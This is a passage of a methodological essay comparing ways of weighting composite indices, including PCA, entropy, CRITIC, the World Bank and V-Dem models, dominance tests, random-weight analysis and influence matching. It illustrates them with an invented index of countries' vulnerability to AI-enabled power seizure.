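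Kovacic's example of the European Skills Index shows how far statistical and conceptual weights can diverge. The index has three parts: developing skills, getting people into work, and matching their skills to jobs. Skills matching correlates weakly with the other two. The loadings on the first principal component are 0.88, 0.84 and 0.51, so PCA gives the three parts weights of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.23. With equal weights, skills matching already had the weakest correlation with the overall score, at 0.64, and PCA weights lower it to 0.52. The index's designers instead gave skills matching the largest weight, 0.40, and the other two parts 0.30 each. Kovacic warns that a poorly correlated indicator may matter a great deal conceptually, and AI exposure is an obvious candidate.

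### Entropy and CRITIC weights

Other statistical methods base weights on different patterns in the data. The entropy method, which Meng uses, turns each country's score into a share of the component's total and gives more weight to components whose shares are more unequal. CRITIC multiplies a component's standard deviation by the sum of (1 − r) over the other components, where r is the correlation with each, so it gives more weight to components that vary a lot and overlap little with the others. In the invented example, AI exposure gets a weight of 0.42 from the entropy method and 0.57 from CRITIC, compared with 0.19 from the squared coefficients of PCA. All three weights come from the same 16 numbers, and none uses information about seizures. If armies everywhere became equally easy to turn against their governments, civil-military exposure would be high in every country, but the entropy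 method and CRITIC would both give it a weight of zero because it would no longer vary.

Meng averages the weights from entropy, CRITIC and a version of PCA. This makes the weights look less arbitrary, but the average has no clear meaning because CRITIC lowers an indicator's weight for correlating with others, while PCA tends to raise it. Eleven countries is also a very small sample for a PCA of about a dozen indicators.

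### The Social Vulnerability Index

The most prominent dispute about using PCA in a vulnerability index concerns the Social Vulnerability Index, which estimates how badly a hazard such as a flood would affect a place's residents, based on characteristics such as income, age and housing. Its builders run a PCA on census data, keep several principal components, decide whether each one as a whole raises or lowers vulnerability, and add them up.

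In *Evaluating social vulnerability indicators*, Spielman, Tuccillo and colleagues (2020) found that different versions of the index could give very different results for the same place with the same data. They also found that a rise in unemployment often lowered a place's measured vulnerability, although unemployment is supposed to increase it. They advise against using the index for policy.

Both faults can arise from the method itself. PCA coefficients depend on all the places in the analysis, so a county's score can change when the builder compares it with the whole country instead of its own state. The unemployment rate enters the index through every principal component the builder keeps, with a positive coefficient in some and a negative one in others. The builder chooses a direction for each principal component, not for each variable, so the negative contributions can outweigh the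 positive ones without anyone intending it. The same fault is easy to see in the invented example, which has only four components, but a builder could easily miss it with 30 variables and several principal components.

Researchers can test an index of disaster vulnerability against real disasters, and *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models* (Rufat 2019) compares several with what happened in Hurricane Sandy. Rufat argues that anyone who builds such an index should be able to complete the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then...", but notes that studies often leave the causal link unexplained and test different indices against different outcomes. The sentence is easy to complete for an index of power seizure, since a small group could take over a more vulnerable country more easily. But nobody can check that index against events, so a backwards sign could go unnoticed for much longer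 than it did in the Social Vulnerability Index.

### Several measures of one thing

Defenders of these methods can reply that the examples misuse them. Factor analysis was designed for indicators that are effects of one hidden cause, whereas the four components are parts of a risk. When an index builder has several noisy measures of the same thing, their correlations help set the weights, because a measure that agrees with the others is probably more accurate.

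Suppose three organisations rate how independent each country's courts are. The first and second ratings correlate at 0.72, the first and third at 0.63, and the second and third at 0.56. If the ratings agree only because they all reflect the courts' true independence, each correlation is the product of two loadings, which measure how closely each rating follows that true independence. The loadings must then be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The builder can calculate them without observing true independence, but needs at least three ratings, because with only two, many pairs of loadings could produce the same correlation.

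The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators use this idea on a large scale. They combine 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and assessments by experts, into scores for over 200 economies on six dimensions such as rule of law and control of corruption. The December 2025 revision, which Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe, keeps the long-standing method, an unobserved components model. In simplified form, for country c and source k,

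rating(c, k) = a(k) + b(k) × [governance(c) + error(c, k)]

Here a(k) and b(k) allow for sources that use their scales differently. After removing those differences, the model weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error:

weight(k) = precision(k) / (1 + sum of all the precisions)

For the three invented ratings of courts, the precisions are about 4.3, 1.8 and 1.0, and the weights are 0.53, 0.22 and 0.12. The weights add up to 0.87 rather than 1 because the model moves every estimate partway towards the world average, and moves it further when the sources are less precise. The model also gives a margin of error. On a scale where countries' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the true score would have a 90% chance of lying within about 0.58 of the estimate.

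The model's main benefit is that it gives each score a margin of error, and Jiang and colleagues keep the model for that reason. When they replaced its weights with equal ones, the two sets of scores for 2024 correlated at 0.97 or more on all six dimensions. Leaving out any one of the 35 sources made just as little difference. With the margins of error included, only a little over 60% of pairs of countries differ clearly in 2024. The revision also holds each source's weight constant from 1996 onwards instead of estimating it again every year, so a country's score can no longer change just because the weights did.

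The weights are reliable only if the sources make unrelated errors. Two rating agencies that read the same newspapers will agree even when the newspapers are wrong, and their agreement will lead the model to overestimate their precision.

The World Bank does not use the model to combine the six dimensions, and publishes no overall score. Jiang and colleagues consider a single index too broad to interpret. They also note that many sources are used for more than one dimension, so the correlations between dimensions partly reflect shared inputs. The same problem applies to the power-seizure index. If one organisation rated both a country's courts and its army, the scores for institutional weakness and civil-military exposure would correlate partly because they shared a source.

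The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project also changes its method as it moves up the hierarchy. More than 5,000 experts have contributed ratings. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistical model that turns these ratings into a score for each indicator. According to V-Dem, an expert's estimated reliability and use of the rating scale determine how much that expert's answers count.

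In *V-Dem Methodology v16*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) next use factor analysis, but only within groups of indicators that share a concept according to the research literature. They fit a single factor to each group 600 times, using different plausible values of the indicators each time, so that uncertainty about the ratings carries over into the result.

Above that level, the team chooses the formula and the weights itself. Half of its electoral democracy index is a weighted average of five scores. Clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression get a quarter each, while suffrage and elected officials get an eighth each because a country can score well on those two through formal rules alone. The other half is the product of the same five scores, so a very low score on any of them lowers the index sharply. Coppedge and colleagues give the two halves equal weight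 because they see good arguments for both and no strong reason to prefer either.

For its broader indices, the team sets one number in the formula by deciding what an imagined country should score. For example, a country halfway up the electoral democracy scale with a perfect score for public deliberation should get 0.5 for deliberative democracy. This resembles the trade-off questions an index builder might put to a panel. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that the precise weights "depend upon one's model of democracy".

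The power-seizure index could follow the same pattern. For institutional weakness, a builder could combine several ratings of the courts with one factor analysis and several ratings of the legislature with another. The builder would then have to choose how much weight to give each institution, because a plotter may need to get past both and a strong court does not make a weak legislature stronger. For AI exposure, factor analysis could likewise combine several measures of how much AI an army uses, but the builder would have to choose how to weight the amount of AI in use against the number of people who control it. These are separate parts of the component and might well be negatively correlated.

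Factor analysis can also give too little weight to an indicator that measures something different from the others in its group. Suppose a builder combines four surveys of officers' loyalty to the constitution with a count of the robots in the presidential guard. If the surveys correlate with one another but not with the count, the model will treat the count as a noisy measure of loyalty and give it almost no weight. V-Dem publishes a uniqueness score for each indicator, which is the share of its variance that the common factor does not explain. A high score may mean that the indicator is unreliable or that it measures something the others do not, and the builder has to examine the indicator itself to tell which.

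## The case against choosing a single set of weights

In an invented example, equal weights put fragile state R 20 points above democracy P, but one expert's pairwise comparisons put P slightly above R. Each method produces a single set of weights, and no record of past seizures can show which set is right. Some researchers conclude that an index's builder should report which results hold under many sets of weights and which depend on the choice, rather than pick one set.

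Cherchye, Lovell and colleagues (2005) make this case in *One Market, One Number?*, a paper on an index of the European Union's internal market. The European Commission asked officials from 14 member states to weight 12 indicators and averaged their answers. For the value of published public procurement, the answers ran from 0 to 35 points out of 100. Averaging gives minority opinions little influence, but Cherchye and colleagues argue that on a panel of real experts, a minority opinion is no less likely to be right. They call agreement on any one set of weights "usually a mirage", and cite the economists James Foster and Amartya Sen, who hold that a precise account of an ambiguous concept should preserve the ambiguity.

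Foster and Sen's advice suits an index of wellbeing better than an index of vulnerability to power seizure, because the right weights for the latter don't depend on anyone's values. But nobody knows those weights yet, which is also a good reason not to present one ranking as settled.

### Dominance

The invented autocracy S dominates Q, meaning that it scores higher on every component, so it ranks above Q whatever the weights are. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that only dominance guarantees a ranking under all weights. If the higher-ranked country scores lower on even one component, putting all the weight there reverses the order. P scores higher than R on AI exposure but lower on the other three components, so their order depends on the weights.

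Dominance also holds under any change of scale that keeps countries in the same order on each component. S would stay above Q if the builder replaced the scores with ranks, or the weighted sum with a geometric mean. The builder can make this comparison without knowing what a point of AI exposure represents.

Foster and colleagues applied the test to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to health, education and income. Of the 15,576 pairs among 177 countries, 69.8% pass, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten do. Australia led Sweden by about 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same margin, but Australia was ahead on all three components and Ireland on only two. Lowering the weights on education and income by 0.05 each and raising the weight on health by 0.10 would put Canada ahead.

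An index of vulnerability to power seizure would probably have fewer such pairs. If components were unrelated, the chance that one of two countries scores higher on all of them would be 1/4 with three components and 1/8 with four. The share for the Human Development Index is much higher than 1/4 because richer countries also tend to be healthier and better educated. If AI exposure correlates negatively with the political components, as it does in the invented example, the share could fall below 1/8.

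### Drawing weights at random

When dominance can't order two countries, a builder can still estimate how much of the range of possible weights favours each. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis does this by drawing a set of weights at random, ranking the countries, repeating this thousands of times and counting how often each country takes each rank. In *SMAA-2*, Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) set out a version for groups whose members don't have to state their preferences.

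With only four countries, it is possible to calculate the results exactly. If every set of weights is equally likely, they are:

| Invented country | 1st (most vulnerable) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 21% | 0% | 78% |
| Q | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| R | 27% | 51% | 0% | 22% |
| S | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

Q always comes third because its scores are exactly halfway between those of P and R, and S dominates it. Real countries' scores would rarely follow such a regular pattern.

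P ranks above R in about 22% of cases. To see why, picture a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, in which each point stands for one set of weights that sum to 1. At each corner, one component has all the weight. P leads R by

80w₄ − 60w₁ − 60w₂ − 40w₃

where w₄ is the weight on AI exposure and the other weights are in the usual order. P leads at the AI corner and R leads at the other three. The countries tie on a flat plane that slices off the AI corner, so the answer is the volume of that slice as a share of the whole tetrahedron.

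On the edge between AI exposure and institutional weakness, only those two components have any weight. The countries tie there when 80w₄ = 60w₁, which is 80/140, or 1/1.75, of the way along the edge from the AI corner. The plane cuts the edge to civil-military exposure at the same fraction. It cuts the edge to elite concentration at 80/120, or 1/1.5. The slice is a smaller tetrahedron that shares the AI corner, and its share of the volume is the product of the three fractions:

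1 / (1.75 × 1.75 × 1.5) ≈ 0.22

Zheng and Zheng (2015) derive formulas for such probabilities in *Fuzzy ranking of human development*. Simulation is easier for a full table of ranks with many countries, and about 10,000 draws are enough to estimate each probability to within about one percentage point.

The method can also be used to find the average weights that produce a given result. In the cases where P ranks above R, the average weight on AI exposure is 0.55, more than twice its average over all cases. A reader who thinks 0.55 is far too high can discount those cases.

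In the largest application here, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Stochastic Multiattribute Acceptability Analysis*, ranked Italy's 20 regions on 65 indicators of wellbeing, using a million sets of random weights. Trentino-South Tyrol came first in 99.96% of draws. No southern region came first in any draw, and the region in last place was always southern. Greco and colleagues conclude that the south does worse however people weight the indicators.

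That conclusion is too strong, because a million random draws over 65 indicators cover much less of the range of possible weights than they seem to. A single indicator almost never gets more than about 4% of the total weight, so the draws leave out anyone who cares mainly about jobs or mainly about clean air. The rankings are stable partly because most draws are fairly close to equal weighting. Random weights vary much more when there are only four components.

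### What "equally likely" assumes

The figure of 22% is the share of possible sets of weights that put P ahead of R. It would also be the probability that P is more vulnerable than R for someone who believed that every set of weights was equally likely to be the right one, but nobody has a good reason to believe that.

Greco and colleagues suggest reading the share as a proportion of people, since each set of weights could represent someone with different priorities. This interpretation makes sense for wellbeing if people's priorities are distributed like the random weights. It doesn't help with a factual question such as what makes a seizure easier.

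There is also more than one way to treat weights evenly. Greco and colleagues draw each weight separately from 0 to 1 and then rescale them all to sum to 1. This produces fewer lopsided sets of weights, and P ranks above R in only 14% of cases. Another builder might first draw the weight on AI exposure from 0 to 1 and then split the rest at random among the three political components, which raises the figure to 60%. The ranking under equal weights also depended on whether politics counted as one component or three.

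The Center for Global Development tested an index with a million sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which lets the builder set the average of each weight. If AI exposure averages 0.4 and the other components average 0.2 each, P ranks above R in 48% of cases under one version of this distribution. This is a reasonable way to include an opinion about the weights, but the builder must already have one.

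### Narrowing the range

Some sets of weights are implausible. If every set is equally likely to be drawn, about one in seven draws gives AI exposure a weight below 0.05, so it would barely affect an index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure. Seth and McGillivray (2018) object to such extremes in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* because they think several components should contribute to a composite index. They propose that people first agree on a minimum and a maximum weight, and then test only the weights in between.

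A builder can run this test without random draws by checking only the corners of the permitted range of weights. The gap between two countries' scores changes linearly with the weights, so a country that leads another at every corner also leads it everywhere inside the range. Suppose everyone agrees that no component should have a weight below 0.2. The range then has four corners, each with a weight of 0.4 on one component and 0.2 on the others. R is ahead of P at three corners and ties with it at the fourth, where AI exposure has the 0.4 weight. The other pairs never change order either, so the ranking is S, R, Q, P throughout, apart from the tie.

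This certainty depends on very strong agreement about the weights. Requiring every weight to be at least 0.2 excludes more than 99% of possible sets, including those of the invented AI researchers who gave AI exposure 55 points out of 100. A minimum of 0.1 is easier to defend and keeps about 22% of possible sets. S then ranks above both P and Q, but whether R ranks above or below P and S still depends on the weights.

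People may find it easier to agree on the components' order of importance than on limits for their weights. Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, so agreeing on one order rules out 23/24 of the possible sets of weights.

| What people agree on | Share of remaining weights that put P above R |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| No weight below 0.1 | 13% |
| No weight below 0.2 | 0% |
| AI exposure matters most, then institutions, civil-military exposure and elites | 76% |
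| AI exposure matters least | 0% |

The fourth row also shows a limit of McClelland's rank weights. They put R slightly ahead for that order, although about three-quarters of the sets of weights that fit it favour P. An agreed order may therefore not settle whether P or R is ahead, and using a single set of weights hides this.

People who disagree about whether P or R should rank higher may only need to agree on the weight for AI exposure. If that weight is below 1/3, R ranks above P however the rest is divided. If it is above 3/7 (about 0.43), P ranks above R. Between those limits, the order depends on the weight given to elite concentration, the political component on which R's lead over P is smallest.

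### Random weights and the Global AI Index

The news company Tortoise Media ranks 62 countries by AI capacity in its Global AI Index. In 2023 the index's weights ranged from 0.26 for research and 0.24 for commercial ventures down to 0.04 for government strategy. Tortoise set them partly by how complete the data were. More complete data are a reason to trust an indicator more, but they don't make what it measures more important.

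Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the index in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*. They drew weights at random for all seven dimensions and placed one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws. (If this produced a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, they used a standard voting rule to break it.)

| Country | Tortoise's weights | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order of importance |
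|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The top three countries keep the same ranks in all three columns. The United Kingdom's fourth place depends on Tortoise's ordering of the dimensions by importance, but not on the exact weights. South Korea's rank is much more sensitive to small changes. Campello and colleagues found that it swapped places with Canada when they moved just 0.01 of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure.

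Campello and colleagues recommend replacing Tortoise's ranking with one derived from random weights, because it is less subjective and more robust. The claim that it is less subjective is doubtful. When the draws favour no dimension, the average random weight is the same for every dimension, so a country's average score equals its score under equal weights. In the invented example, placing countries by majority gives S, R, Q, P, which is also the order under equal weights. The second column therefore mostly shows the effect of replacing Tortoise's priorities with something close to equal weighting. The claim of robustness is partly circular, because they measured it by how closely each ranking matched the random draws, and they had built their own ranking from those draws. The counts of how often each country takes each rank are more useful than the single final ranking.

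### Weights that suit each country

Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each country the weights that produce its best possible score. Cherchye and colleagues favour it because a government then can't blame a poor score on someone else's priorities. A poor score under the most favourable weights reflects the country's own performance.

In the usual version, a higher component score means better performance. For each country c, a computer solves

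maximise w₁x₁(c) + w₂x₂(c) + …

subject to w₁x₁(j) + w₂x₂(j) + … ≤ 1 for every country j, with no negative weights. Here x₁(c) is country c's score on the first component. A result of 1 means that no other country does better under the weights that suit country c best. A result of 0.8 means that even under those weights, some other country does better, and country c reaches only 80% of the best total.

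The drawback is that a country can often get a perfect score by ignoring everything it does badly. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) used the method in *The Token Efficiency Index* to score how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on AI. Seven got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all the weight on one of the three measures. *Rank-optimal weighting*, by Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), reports a similar result for the OECD's Better Life Index, in which 19 of the 36 countries can each come first under some choice of weights.

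In a risk index, the flattering weights make a country look least vulnerable. If a president had just taken personal control of the army's AI, these weights could keep the rise in AI exposure from affecting the country's score. An index builder who wants to give early warning might therefore use the weights that make each country look most vulnerable. The case for this depends on how much harm each kind of error could do. A false alarm may lead a country to check its safeguards unnecessarily, whereas a missed warning could contribute to the loss of its democracy.

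The range of a country's possible index scores is easy to calculate. If the weights only have to be non-negative and sum to 1, it runs from the country's lowest component score to its highest.

| Invented country | Lowest and highest, no limits | Lowest and highest, no weight below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 to 90 | 28 to 70 |
| Q | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| R | 10 to 80 | 30 to 72 |
| S | 55 to 80 | 61.5 to 76.5 |

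The ranges for P and R are too wide to be very informative about either country. Ranking countries by their highest scores is also misleading. With no limits on the weights, P comes first at 90 and S ties with R at 80, although S ranks above P in more than 99% of equally likely draws. A minimum weight of 0.1 puts S first. Cherchye and colleagues instead use the experts' own answers to set the limits, so the weights can vary only as much as the panel disagrees.

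Unfavourable weights would work better for warning about individual countries than for ranking them. If P scores 90 because of its AI exposure, the published result should name that component so that readers know what the warning is about. Comparing P's 90 with R's 80 is less useful, because the two scores come from different weights. A builder could produce much the same warnings by flagging any country whose score on one component exceeds a threshold.

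### Readers who want one ranking

The main practical objection is that people want to know who comes first. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that readers look mostly at ranks, whatever warnings come with them. If a table gives R's rank as anywhere from first to fourth, journalists may ignore the table or pick the rank that makes the best headline. Someone with a limited budget for protecting institutions also needs more than a range of ranks to decide which country to help.

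One response is to let readers choose the weights. The OECD's website lets visitors weight each part of the Better Life Index from 0 to 5. This works well for wellbeing, but most visitors to an index of vulnerability to power seizure would not know how much AI exposure should count, and a government could easily search for the weights that made it look safest.

Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018) propose another option in *σ-µ efficiency analysis*, which is to report each unit's average score over all the permitted weights along with the standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varies as the weights change. If all weights are equally likely, P has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 13, R has 60 and 13, S has 71 and about 5, and Q has 50 and 0. This is compact, but readers could easily take Q's zero to mean that its vulnerability is certain, when it means only that Q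 scores 50 on everything.

A builder can also publish one ranking and mark which parts of it would survive other weights. Seth and McGillivray consider equal weights broadly defensible on this condition, and even Cherchye and colleagues accept that a test of robustness needs some specific model to start from. For the invented countries, the note beside the ranking could be short:

> S is more vulnerable than Q under any weights. R is more vulnerable than P if AI exposure has less than a third of the weight, and less vulnerable if AI exposure has more than 43%.

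Some readers would skip the note, but they would be no worse off than if the ranking had no note. A funder choosing between P and R would learn that the choice depends on how much AI exposure matters, and could ask people who study coups and AI about that before spending the money.

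## How much the choice of weights changes the results

Changing the weights can reorder much of a ranking or barely affect it, depending on how the component scores vary and correlate. For the same reason, a component's actual influence on countries' index scores can be very different from its weight.

In the invented example, the index correlates at about 0.86 with institutional weakness and at −0.22 with AI exposure, so the four components are not equally important even though their weights are equal.

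### Weight and influence

The gap between weight and influence comes from the way variances add up. The variance of a set of scores is the square of their standard deviation, and the covariance of two components is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For a weighted sum of four components,

Var(index) = w₁²Var(x₁) + w₂²Var(x₂) + w₃²Var(x₃) + w₄²Var(x₄) + 2w₁w₂Cov(x₁, x₂) + 2w₁w₃Cov(x₁, x₃) + …

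with one covariance term for each of the six pairs. The builder chooses the w's, but the variances and covariances depend on the countries.

With equal weights, the four variance terms in the invented example add up to 145. The three pairs of political components add another 151, because those components tend to rise and fall together. The three pairs that include AI exposure subtract 161, which leaves the index with a variance of 135.

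The same arithmetic gives the covariance between AI exposure and the index:

0.25 × (969 − 1,291) ≈ −80

Here 969 is the variance of AI exposure, and −1,291 is the sum of its covariances with the three political components. AI exposure has by far the largest variance of the four components, but its negative correlations with the other three more than offset that variance.

| Invented example, equal weights | Weight | Correlation with index | Squared correlation | Effective weight |
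|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional weakness | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Civil-military exposure | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Elite concentration | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| AI exposure | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The effective weight in the last column is the component's weight times its covariance with the index, divided by the variance of the index. Effective weights add up to 1, apart from rounding. If the three political components share the remaining weight equally, AI exposure is negatively correlated with the index when its weight is below about 0.31.

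The equal weights still set the trade-offs between indicators, because they determine how much a country's index value changes when its score on one indicator changes. An indicator's influence is how much it contributes to the differences between countries at a particular time.

### Six indices with unexpected influences

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and office work to count equally in evaluating staff. The dean averages the three scores. Suppose first that they are uncorrelated, but that publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have variances of 1. The squared correlation with the average is then 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. (The paper prints 0.016 instead of 0.11, but squared correlations with a sum of uncorrelated variables have to add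 up to 1.)

The dean can fix this by standardising the scores, but even with equal weights, correlations between the scores can make some count more than others. If teaching and office work correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for office work and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research.

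To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues use a statistic that Karl Pearson proposed in 1905, the correlation ratio:

influence of component i = Var(average index score at each value of xᵢ) / Var(index)

To measure a component's influence on the index, the analyst plots the index against the component and fits a smooth curve through the points. The influence is the variance of the curve's heights divided by the variance of the index. It estimates the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if every country had the same score on that component. When the curve is a straight line, the influence equals the squared correlation between the component and the index.

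They compared influences with weights in six indices. For each index, the table shows the pair of components with the largest mismatch.

| Index | Pair of components | Ratio of weights | Ratio of influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Performance per staff member / articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions / academics' opinions | 0.25 | 0.67 |
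| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrolment / income | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Life expectancy / income | 1 | 0.93 |
| Index of African Governance | Human development / rule of law | 1 | 0.66 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world / sustainable use of resources | 1 | 0.09 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of income's weight but almost the same influence. Correlations between the four indicators ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so they ranked countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

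The Sustainable Society Index has the opposite problem. Its two most heavily weighted parts have equal weights, but holding one constant would reduce the variance of the index by 64%, and holding the other constant would reduce it by only 6%. Correlations among its five parts go as low as −0.62. An index that includes AI exposure could easily have the same problem.

Part of the mismatch in the first three rows comes from how Paruolo and colleagues measure influence. Their measure is based on squares, so among uncorrelated components with equal spreads, one with half the weight of another has a quarter of the influence. Comparing a ratio of weights with a ratio of squares therefore shows a gap even when nothing is wrong. This objection doesn't apply to the last three rows, where the weights are equal.

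Squaring also hides the sign, as it does with PCA weights. In the invented example, the squared correlation of 0.05 makes AI exposure seem to have a little influence in the right direction, when the correlation is actually negative. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their measure to effective weights partly because effective weights can be negative, and a negative number cannot be a share of variance. But the negative sign matters for this index, and publishing the ordinary correlation next to each weight would show it.

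### Weights that would produce the intended influence

A builder who dislikes these results can look for weights that give each component the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five of the six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index. In four of the five, the only solution included negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where the two parts meant to matter equally needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

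*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) examines why this happens by splitting each component's influence on the index into two parts. The uncorrelated part is the share of the index's variance explained by the variation in the component that the other components can't predict. The correlated part is the rest of the influence, which comes from the component's links with the others. If the correlated part is nearly all of the influence, changing the component's weight will make little difference.

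In the Resource Governance Index, which covers oil, gas and mining in 58 countries, the components' weights differ from their influence on the scores. The developers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. When Becker and colleagues rescaled the influences to sum to 1, reporting practices had 0.30 and the component for safeguards and quality controls had 0.28. To give reporting practices twice the influence of each other component, the developers would have to use a weight of 1.30 for reporting and −0.46 for safeguards, so a country would lose points for having better safeguards.

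Ruling out negative weights puts almost all the weight on reporting practices. Each component's influence on the index comes somewhat closer to its target, but South Africa drops 31 places in the ranking and Algeria rises 18.

The Good Country Index has seven equally weighted components, so each should have a seventh of the total influence, or 0.14. International peace and security has only 0.02 because it correlates negatively with the other six. When Becker and colleagues adjusted the weights, Sudan rose 86 places in the ranking of 125 countries.

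Matching worked well for an index of how much water European landscapes retain. With equal weights, the influences of its five indicators ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. Because the indicators hardly correlated, positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29 were enough to make the influences equal. The influences had differed mostly because the indicators had different spreads, which are much easier to correct for than strong correlations.

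Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give a formula that finds the matching weights directly. The builder standardises the components, lists the intended influences as t, and calculates

w = R⁻¹t

where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the correlation matrix. Each component's correlation with the resulting index is then proportional to its entry in t. A builder who wants to set shares of variance enters their square roots, so that a component meant to have four times the influence of another gets a 2 against a 1. The weights can then be rescaled to sum to 1 as long as their total is positive.

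An example with two components shows where the negative weights come from. Suppose X should correlate twice as strongly with the index as Y does, and X and Y correlate at r. The formula gives X and Y weights in the proportion (2 − r) to (1 − 2r), so Y's weight is negative when r is above 0.5.

| Correlation between X and Y | Weight on X | Weight on Y |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
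| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −1 |

If indicators X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, an index made of X alone correlates half as strongly with Y as with X, so Y needs no weight to have half of X's influence. If their correlation is 0.8, Y has more than half of X's influence even with a weight of zero, and only a negative weight can reduce it to half.

The formula does not work on the invented example, because a correlation matrix of four components has no inverse when it is calculated from only four countries. This would probably not be a problem with real data on nearly 200 countries.

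### When matching is a mistake

Beauducel and Kock argue that if a builder has good reasons for certain weights, it is hard to justify letting accidental correlations distort them. They suggest using their matching method for investment funds. A fund with 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds may get far more than 60% of its risk from the shares, and the method would let the manager divide the risk itself. The method suits funds because the variance of a fund's returns is a measure of its risk.

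The variance of a vulnerability index measures how much countries differ, not how much risk each one faces. Matching the components' influence on the index would therefore correct the wrong thing. Suppose, in a larger invented set of countries, that the three political components all correlate at 0.8 with one another and at −0.4 with AI exposure. To have equal influence, AI exposure needs a weight of 0.475 on standardised scores and each political component needs 0.175. If AI then spreads through badly governed states until every correlation is 0.8, the matching weights all become 0.25.

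Matching reduces the amount of institutional weakness that one standard deviation of AI exposure can offset from 2.7 standard deviations to one. Like matched weights, PCA weights have the fault of changing whenever the correlations change. If experts had set the original trade-off by judging how much each component helps a plotter, matching would override their judgments.

Matching also distorts the ranking when countries barely differ on a component. If nearly every army were equally easy to turn against its government, civil-military exposure should have little influence on the ranking, however dangerous exposed armies are. Giving it a quarter of the influence would magnify tiny differences between countries, many of which are probably errors in the scores.

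Matching is sometimes reasonable. The dean promised that three kinds of work would count equally when staff were compared, which is close to a promise about influence. Even then, Becker and colleagues advise against applying the matching weights blindly, and use them mainly to learn which weights have little effect and which components an index could do without. A milder option is to follow the Global Innovation Index, whose developers use only weights of 0.5 and 1 to bring the components' influences closer together.

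A builder can also measure the mismatch without correcting it. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the indicator for fairness correlates at 0.93 with the score for its part of the index, and the indicator for environmental impact at 0.70. The team considered rebalancing the two but kept equal weights because they are simpler and easier to communicate. For the power-seizure index, the better reason to leave the weights unchanged is that they are meant to represent trade-offs.

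### How far rankings move

The OECD also used the Technology Achievement Index to compare five weighting methods. Finland ties for first with the United States and Sweden under benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, which the table omits.

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Budget allocation | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Korea | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
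| Norway | 12 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Finland ranks first and Slovenia ranks at or near the bottom under every method. Korea rises to second under AHP because the experts' comparisons gave technology exports and university enrolment almost half the total weight, and Korea does well on at least one of them.

Norway's rank falls as the weight on technology exports rises. Norway ranks 9th with factor analysis (a weight of 0.06), 12th with equal weights (0.125), 13th with budget allocation (0.18) and 16th with AHP (0.21). This makes sense for a country that mostly exports oil and gas. Technology exports are the only one of the eight indicators that correlates negatively with the sum of the others, at about −0.11. Changing the weight on an indicator that correlates positively with the rest would probably have moved Norway much less.

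Rankings can also be very stable. The Sentience Readiness Index scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Two of its six categories have weights of 20% and the other four have 15%. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Rost (2026) found that the ranking under equal weights had a correlation of 0.995 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Only one jurisdiction moved to a different readiness tier.

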